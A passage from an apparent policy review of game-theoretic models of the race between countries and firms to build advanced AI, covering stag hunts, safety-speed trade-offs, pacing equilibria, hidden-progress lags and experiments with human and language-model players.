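Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, made a fuller case, starting from the assumption behind the race, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country. If so, they argued, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished, and losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it. Even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. They concluded that each country would rather not build superintelligence if it trusted the other not to, which makes the game a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

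In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their description.) With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so, which supports their claim that verification could be "far from perfect". But the threshold is this low because they value mutual cooperation five times as highly as defecting alone, and advocates of racing would reject that valuation.

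Katzke and Futerman also show how a country that fears disaster might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and regards the two outcomes as equally bad. It then builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If it saw only a 5% chance that China would build, it would hold back.

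A reader commenting on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputed the ratings, suggesting that the value of winning could equal or exceed the harm of doom, since the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe for whatever it valued. The crossover would then be 50% or higher. The reader doubted that real decision-makers think on that scale, but added that they might consider their own lives, since superintelligence built soon could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The essay's author replied that most government officials do not take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might.

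The prospect of longer life could also change the game. If a cure for ageing reached everybody whichever side won, it would make every outcome with a well-controlled AI better than a permanent pause. With a 10% chance of losing control, both sides would prefer racing together to never building AI if the shared benefit were more than a ninth as large as the harm from doom. The game would then be a deadlock, which more trust would not resolve. A pause of a few years would give up much less of the benefit, because most people alive now would still be alive when it ended. This argument against pausing is therefore far stronger against a permanent ban.

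The two sides may also disagree about the risk. Suppose losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the United States puts the risk at 20% while China puts it at 2%. The United States would pause if China did, but China would build whatever the United States did. The only equilibrium is for both to race, even though the United States would prefer a mutual pause to any other outcome. A mutual pause therefore requires the leaders of both countries to believe that the danger is high, and each to know that the other believes it.

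Worry about disaster can even make a developer race harder, if it trusts itself more than its rival to keep control. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of keeping control. If the loss is 90, and a developer gives itself a 90% chance of keeping control and its rival 80%, the premium is 9, which puts a number on the lesser-evil argument. If both developers consider themselves the safer one, both add the premium, even though at least one of them is wrong.

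### What coming first is worth

Both tests depend on how much better it is to be first. Aschenbrenner expected the difference to be enormous. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. He feared that a laggard might never catch up if there were an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research even faster.

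Like Amodei, he thought the United States could spend part of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan needs China to let the United States get there without attacking first. It also needs an American government that wants to spend the lead on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring world domination. AI may improve in many small steps, in which case a developer at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping a large lead would also be hard. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies reach about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out a determined state. A country that could not steal the leading model might sabotage or bomb the data centre. In the RAND model, theft weakens the case for racing in two ways. It narrows the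 gap between A and B, and it brings x closer to one half, because the slower country can catch up by copying. If x rises from 0.3 to 0.45, the gain from racing alone falls from 1.6 to 0.4.

Their payoff tables support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. They lower P to 1 because a race is dangerous, and T to 3 because domination is doubtful. Racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint, so they say that racing is no longer dominant. But racing is still better when the rival races, and no worse when the rival holds back. They do warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers. To get a real stag hunt, they would need to lower the payoff for racing alone to account for the danger too, as the RAND model and the August essay both do.

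Few technologies have given one country a lasting victory. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers. Some inventors got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thought AI would be more like the stealth bomber, where a country that is two years behind has a slightly worse version. He made an exception for an intelligence explosion, but considered one unlikely while computing power was so often the limit. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of one were arguably visible, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering.

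The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a given length matters. If AI capability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as capable. Evidence that followers have so far caught up within months therefore doesn't show that they would do so in an intelligence explosion.

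Arbel and Tokson expect returns to diminish even when AI improves itself, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. They therefore expect a rival to catch up soon after its own systems reach the same stage. They admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, and attribute them to factories and manufacturing know-how, which are harder to copy than software. But frontier AI also needs advanced chips and huge data centres, so a lead in computing power might last longer than a lead in ideas.

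They also point out that a military lead doesn't last by itself. To make it permanent, the winner would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. An American leader who would never do any of these should not count permanent domination as part of A. That leader might still fear that China would do one of them, which would lower B.

A large first-mover advantage may come with a large risk. Alexander argues that if AI went from slightly above human ability to godlike powers overnight, nobody would have time to correct its faults along the way. Katzke and Futerman agree that the rapid improvement needed for a decisive advantage would also make control hardest.

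In the RAND model, this means that A − B and c would rise together. With x still at 0.3, in a slow world where A − B is 2 and c is 0.2, the gain from racing alone is 0.4, so the game is a mild prisoner's dilemma in which the race leaves each country only 0.2 worse off. In a fast world, A − B might be 40 and the gain from racing alone would be 8. If c is 20, the game is a stag hunt despite the huge prize. If c is only 5, it is a prisoner's dilemma with very high stakes, and Aschenbrenner's fear that a treaty would collapse is justified. Which value of c is right depends on whether a developer could keep control of an AI system while it improved that quickly.

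## Allowing for unequal rivals and for how people behave

The models in the previous section gave both sides the same abilities and assumed that each would find and make its best choice. Real rivals are unequal, and the people who decide for them may not calculate so carefully. Researchers have tackled the first problem with models of a leader and a follower, and the second by paying people to compete in a race set up as an experiment.

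### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, in which several unequal teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

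A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is enmity. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or total safety if the figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams grows, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by being reckless. It also falls as enmity grows, because winning becomes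 more valuable.

Letting teams see each other's capabilities can make a disaster more likely. The most capable team then always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting further. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Teams that can't see how close they are have no reason to cut safety that far.

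The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2, so differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage gained by dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
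| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

However, extra teams can slightly reduce the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Full information can also be safer than knowing only one's own capability when capability matters little and enmity is low.

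Knowing how close a rival is can make a race more reckless. Verification is still valuable in a stag hunt because it shows whether a rival is keeping a promise, which makes an agreement possible. Inspectors who revealed both facts could do some harm as well as good. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, though, secrecy makes trust harder to build.

This model assumes that a disaster has a payoff of 0, which makes racing more likely because, at full enmity, a disaster is then no worse than losing to a rival. Anyone who thinks extinction would be worse than a rival's victory needs a model in which a disaster can have a lower payoff than losing.

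### A frontrunner and a laggard

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built such a model. A frontrunner and a laggard, both states, each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Five quantities determine the payoffs:

- Δ, the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size. It is 0 when the two are equal.
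- σ, the technological uncertainty, or how unsure everyone is about what building superintelligence takes. When σ is small, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. (In the previous section W meant the whole gain from winning.)
- C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, compared with the value of a safe win. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning is good.
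- r, the chance that a state loses control if it races and wins. The model sets r at 15% for a state that races and at zero for one that pauses.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance, although typical forecasts of outright extinction are nearer 5%.

If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner does best to pause too when

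C ≥ W × Q × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) / r − 1

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Q, the chance that the frontrunner comes second when both states make the same choice, is 1/(1 + exp(Δ/σ)). The term in brackets reflects the extra speed a state gains by racing.

If the winner of a race gets everything, W is 1. With Δ and σ both set at 0.1, Q is 1/(1 + 2.718), or 0.269, and the term in brackets is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 0.777. Multiplying these and dividing by 0.15 gives 1.39, so the threshold is 0.39. The frontrunner would keep to a mutual pause if it thought losing control was more than 0.39 times as bad as winning is good.

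The laggard is harder to satisfy because its formula has 0.731 in place of 0.269, which raises the threshold to 2.79. Racing while the other side pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 62%, but the frontrunner's only from 73% to 92%. The laggard also takes less risk for this larger gain, because it can lose control only if it wins.

Two more formulas show when each state would pause even if its rival races. Together, the four thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. The table shows the values of C that lead to each one, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

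| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Trust game | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% (gap of 0.1) | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% (gap of 0.2) | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The trust game is a stag hunt. In the other columns only one outcome is stable.

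Near-parity favours racing because extra speed helps the frontrunner most when the rivals are close. If the laggard pauses, racing raises the frontrunner's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when the two are level, but only from 88% to 97% when it has a large lead. A race between equals can therefore continue until C reaches 8.9, while a frontrunner with an 88% chance stops racing once C passes 1.4. But racing is the only equilibrium over a wider range with a small lead (second row) than at exact equality (first row), because the laggard has more to gain by catching up.

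The fourth column matters most for judging what technology leaders say. Suppose C is 2 and the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both race. The laggard will race whatever the frontrunner does. If the frontrunner races too, the chance that someone loses control is 15%, and the frontrunner's payoff is 0.45. If it pauses, its chance of winning falls to 62%, but the chance that someone loses control falls to about 6%, and its payoff rises to 0.51. A leader at the frontrunner who said "They won't stop" would be right about the laggard, but the frontrunner would still do better to pause.

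Pausing also becomes easier to sustain when winning matters less or uncertainty is greater. Between equal rivals, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 instead lowers that threshold by a similar amount, and lowers the point at which both pause for certain from 8.9 to 2.2.

The two states might not value winning equally. A reader made this point in a comment on *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay on the model from Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. The reader thought that the superintelligence race was mostly an American idea and that China mainly wanted to spread cheap models through its industry. If that makes W only 0.2 for China, then China would gain nothing by racing while America paused, even if it were far behind and whatever the value of C.

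Restraint is probably less attractive than it looks in the model. When both states pause, one of them still wins, with the usual odds and no risk. This is closer to pacing with perfect safety than to a real pause, which would postpone the prize for everyone. If careful development also carried some risk, holding back would be worth less. The result also depends on setting r at 15%. With r at 5%, two equal states would need C to be at least 2.9, not 1.6, before a mutual pause was stable.

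### Whether people see more danger than before

States act on how large their leaders think C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and the statement on extinction that company heads signed two months later. Governments followed with an American executive order on AI safety, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in Britain, and a network of national safety institutes.

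Most of this happened in 2023 and 2024, and governments can change direction, as the US did when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The polls in the paper do not establish a trend either. In 2023, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61% of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity, but the two figures answer different questions, and each is a single reading.

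According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In a second poll, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. The growth in worry may therefore put little pressure on a Republican administration, whose own voters are less alarmed.

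Many Americans would nevertheless accept a slower pace. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 47% said American AI companies should slow down and 30% said they should stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

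The percentages depend on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer if offered one, as 37% did in a Pew Research Center survey. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five. But the opinions of American voters are only indirect evidence about American officials, and no evidence about Chinese leaders.

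Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited" because investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. This may be too pessimistic. In their own model, two equal states that put C at 5 are in the trust game and may be racing only because neither trusts the other. Their investment and rhetoric could look the same as those of states that expect to benefit from racing.

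### People in an experimental race

All these models assume that players respond to risk in the way that maximises their payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an experimental race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and asked each to act as a company competing with one rival.

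In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied.

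A winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The three versions of the experiment, called treatments, set p at 10%, 60% and 90%.

Without the prize and the setback, the game would be a deadlock, since both players would earn more if both chose Unsafe. Over a race of average length, two players who always choose Safe each expect half the prize (50 points) plus nine points, or 59. Two who always choose Unsafe each collect 50 plus 18, or 68, but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so they expect 68(1 − p). When p is above about 13%, both do worse by always choosing Unsafe than they would if both always chose Safe.

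A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe has an expected payoff of 121.6(1 − p), and the rival gets 5.4. If these are the only two strategies, then as p rises, the game becomes each of the four described at the start in turn.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Game | Treatments in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Deadlock | 10% |
| 13% to 51% | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
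| 51% to 92% | Stag hunt | 60% and 90% |
| Above 92% | Harmony | None |

Real players can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, which makes complete restraint hard to sustain. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even when p is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player expects about 99 points instead of 59. In a winner-takes-all race, an agreement therefore has to detect even small violations.

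The participants responded much less to risk than the theory suggests. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when p was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Raising p from 10% to 60% turned a deadlock into a stag hunt, but reduced Unsafe play by only eight percentage points, or about a third of a standard deviation.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected less Unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe play, but found no link. They added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results.

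They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if a rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The kind of analysis they had planned in advance gave a smaller effect, about 1.3 times, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

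The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not reduce Unsafe play.

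It helps if rivals copy each other, because restraint can then spread as well as recklessness. A leader who is certain that rivals would carry on is assuming that they won't copy restraint. But the experiment did not assign moves at random, so it can't show that one player's caution caused the other's.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

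The models also played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Two players who trusted each other would do the same, because mutual Unsafe play has a higher payoff than mutual Safe play at 10% and a much lower one at 90%. People behaved almost the same way at both risk levels.

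The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did, with 48% of the weight in a statistical model of their choices. For GPT-5-nano it had only 4%, and the distance between the players mattered far more. For Claude Sonnet 5 the rival's last move had 51%, about as much as for people, but Claude's own last move came second, whereas people's own last move mattered least.

Small changes to the instructions could outweigh all of this. When Pham and colleagues told models that the head of their company was very cautious or very fond of risk, the share of Unsafe choices changed by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules of the game correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. A language model's moves are therefore poor evidence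 of what a person would do in the same position, and even poorer evidence of what a government would do.

### From players to firms and states

The human participants are better evidence, but they played for little money. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and nobody could earn a bonus of more than £5. Someone who gambles with £2 might be more careful with a company or a country. Each participant also decided alone, without the boards, advisers, regulators and voters who influence real decisions.

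Another difference is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, so a player who fell behind was safe. Losing control of an advanced AI system would also harm developers who had fallen behind, so holding back alone is less attractive in reality than it was in the experiment. On the other hand, some company heads and officials presumably worry about harming other people, which the participants had no reason to do.

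The players also could not talk, make agreements or inspect each other, so the experiment does not test the measures that might stop a race. Everyone faced a rival under the same rules, and no group worked alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the Unsafe play came from competition.

Even so, the results count against the idea that greater danger alone will make competitors careful. Participants who had passed a test on the rules barely changed their behaviour when the possible penalty rose sixfold. AI companies' own records could show whether they behave any differently, for example whether they shorten safety testing after a rival releases a new model.

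## Following the race over time, with safety research and delayed information

Most of the models so far give each player a single choice. Real developers decide again every few months how fast to go, and they can respond to what their rivals did last time. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, but it helps less when the race has a prize at the end.

### Punishing a rival that races

Suppose A and B play their original prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, round after round. Both follow a rule called the grim trigger, which means they hold back until the other player races once, then race forever. A player who races first gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses two points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Holding back is therefore better if there is always more than a one-in-three chance of another round.

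This works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they knew, both would race in that round, because neither could be punished afterwards. Since both would race in the last round anyway, the threat of doing so would deter nobody from racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

The game would also end when AGI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. A country that builds AGI while its rival is still holding back might never face punishment. Abraham and colleagues therefore extend their model to many rounds. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in a given round and the two countries choose again. Otherwise, the game ends and they receive the payoffs of the one-shot model.

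In the earlier case, racing alone adds 1.6 to a country's payoff but creates a danger that subtracts 1. Under the grim trigger, a country that starts racing has an advantage for only one round, because its rival then races too. It gains the 1.6 only if AGI arrives in that round, but it loses the 1 whenever AGI arrives, because the race continues until then. Restraint therefore holds if (1 − p) × 1.6 is less than 1, where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. This requires p to be above 0.375.

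A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. If AGI is a year away on average, restraint holds in this example as long as both countries can react within seven and a half months. If the gap between coming first and coming second were five times as large and the danger stayed the same, they would have to react within six weeks.

Restraint also becomes harder to maintain as AGI approaches. The model keeps p the same in every round, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation, but countries that saw AGI coming would expect p to fall. If both countries could foresee the round in which restraint would collapse, neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before it. Tan similarly expects inspections to slow the race during development but leave it unstable at the final "breakout" stage.

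Whether restraint holds also depends on what the countries get before AGI arrives. Suppose p is 0.9, so that AGI is ten rounds away on average, and each country gets 1 in every round without AGI, however fast they go. Restraint then holds easily. Suppose instead that each country gets 1.1 per round if both race, and a country that races alone gets 1.2. A country can then expect a total of 15 from permanent restraint, 14.9 from a permanent race and 15.15 from breaking the agreement. Both countries still prefer restraint to a race, but the agreement fails because each expects more from breaking it.

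Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is far enough away, restraint can last if mutual pacing gives developers a higher payoff in the meantime than mutual racing does. For companies that depend on selling each new model, mutual racing may well give the higher payoff.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 prompted the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) to ask whether firms could slow down without a government making them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm earns profits continuously instead of competing for a final prize, and can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).

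Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances a safety threshold at a steady speed. While both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the chance may grow as capability gets further ahead. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Five quantities determine what the firms do:

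- α (alpha), how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit. If α is 2, a small advance of 0.01 raises profit by about 2%.
- β (beta), how strongly the rival's progress lowers that profit. It is smaller than α, so both firms earn more when they advance together.
- g, the speed of the safety threshold, between 0 and 1. A firm that paces along the threshold moves at speed g.
- r, the rate at which a firm discounts future profits. A patient firm has a low r.
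- The effective hazard, which sums up the danger of racing. A hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make permanent racing, starting at the threshold, worth as much to a firm as it is under the true, possibly rising, hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms race no matter what has happened. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait for it. Once they are level, both firms race up to the safety threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up.

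Two cutoffs for the effective hazard determine which plans are equilibria. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both plans are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, only the pacing plan is an equilibrium.

With a constant hazard and α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The lower cutoff is the hazard at which two firms starting at the threshold, each earning profit at a rate of 1, do equally well if both pace or both race. If both pace, profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and are discounted at a rate of 3, so the stream of profits is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the risk of disaster adds the hazard to the discount rate, so the stream is worth 1/(3 + hazard − 1), or 1/(2 + hazard). The two values are equal when the hazard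 is 0.5.

| Hazard | Value of permanent racing | Value of permanent pacing | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.4 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | Pacing only |

Pacing fails in the first row because a firm can always get at least 0.435 by racing, even if its rival races too.

The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader paces for a moment instead of racing, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, or 1.0, but avoids the hazard for that moment, because the hazard depends on the highest capability, which is the leader's. Pacing is better for the leader if the hazard is above 1.0. The choice does not depend on β, since the rival advances at full speed either way.

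The lower cutoff is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If the unit of time is a decade, profits in the example grow by about 10% a year in a race and 5% a year with pacing. Two firms can then sustain pacing only if racing has at least a 5% chance each year of destroying both businesses. The three hazards in the table are roughly 3%, 8% and 12% a year.

### When both outcomes are possible

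The claim that the race is inevitable is hardest to judge in the middle range. A firm that says its rival would carry on may be right, because racing is an equilibrium. But with the same profits and danger, both firms could also be pacing, and both would be better off.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which danger grows with distance from safety and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm at the threshold is 0.1 units of capability ahead of its rival. If it paces until the rival draws level, and the rival then paces too, both stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, only about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start.

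The racing equilibrium also makes pacing possible in this range when firms rely on a grim trigger. Each firm paces because it believes the other would respond to a breach by racing permanently, and the threat is credible because racing is then the best response to racing. Above the upper cutoff, the threat is not credible at some points, since a firm with a lead might prefer to slow down, but the danger alone gives the firms enough reason to pace.

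Firms that have already passed the safety threshold are harder to stop because their existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, while their profits stop growing. With a hazard of 0.8 in the worked example, two firms level with each other would pause rather than keep racing only if safety could catch up within about 0.1 units of time, or a year if the unit is a decade. At a hazard of 1.2, they would wait almost twice as long. If AI capability is already years ahead of safety, the profit motive is unlikely to produce a pause, even where it could have sustained pacing from the start.

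### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that paces gives up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3, which allowed only racing before, now allows only pacing.

This calculation assumes that the full hazard appears as soon as capability passes the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing itself less dangerous, because racing firms pull ahead of safety more slowly. Suppose the hazard grows by k for each unit that capability is ahead. With the other numbers unchanged, racing is an equilibrium for k up to about 7.5 when g is 0.5, and this limit falls only to 4 as g approaches 1. When k is below 4, faster safety research alone cannot remove the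 racing equilibrium as long as it remains slower than the maximum speed of development.

Patience favours pacing for a related reason. In a race the hazard rises over time, and a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years. If the hazard is constant, later years are no more dangerous than earlier ones, and patience does not affect the cutoffs.

Surprisingly, stronger rivalry lets firms sustain pacing against a smaller danger. A higher β means each firm's progress takes more profit from the other, so the two gain less by advancing together. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

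### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm has immediately seen what the other is doing. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. The rival sees the capability only once it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring profit and danger.

A firm that secretly races for the whole lag L builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can react. The rival then races too but never closes the gap, so a longer lag makes cheating more profitable. With a lag of 0.35 in the worked example, the cheating firm ends up 0.175 units ahead, and its profits are about 19% higher than in a level race.

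Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing whatever the lag. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it with any lag. In between, there is a longest lag at which pacing still holds. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits for the worked example:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

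If the unit of time is a decade, a lag of 0.35 is three and a half years. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the same lag would be about four months, so a disclosure rule that works in a slow industry could fail in a faster one.

The lag L is a parameter of the game, like the size of the prize or the speed of safety research. At a hazard of 0.8, shortening the lag from 0.5 to 0.3 makes pacing an equilibrium, even though firms trust each other no more and AI is just as profitable. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. But racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency doesn't guarantee pacing.

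The model probably understates the problem of secrecy, because in it an AI system has no effect until its release. A real developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, so a hidden lead could grow faster than L × (1 − g). An unreleased system might also cause a disaster before any rival knew it existed.

However, faster detection isn't always helpful. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops developing AI can never start again. If its rival takes a long time to notice, stopping first is such a disadvantage that the race can continue forever. With quick enough detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would prefer the other to stop first. Both therefore wait, and development goes past the point where they would have stopped if they could observe each other perfectly. The shorter the average delay in detection,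 the less far past that point it goes.

The same paper also considers a firm that suspects its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. If that suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. If it is moderate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then eliminate the immediate-stopping equilibrium, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Even faster detection restores it, because a firm that stops first can count on a quick response.

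### A pause that leaves less and less time to respond

The time available to catch a cheat can also change while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leader and a follower that both pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with a stationary leader, because much of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. After a one-year pause, the extra computing power would cut this to 8.6 months, and after two years to 5.7 months.

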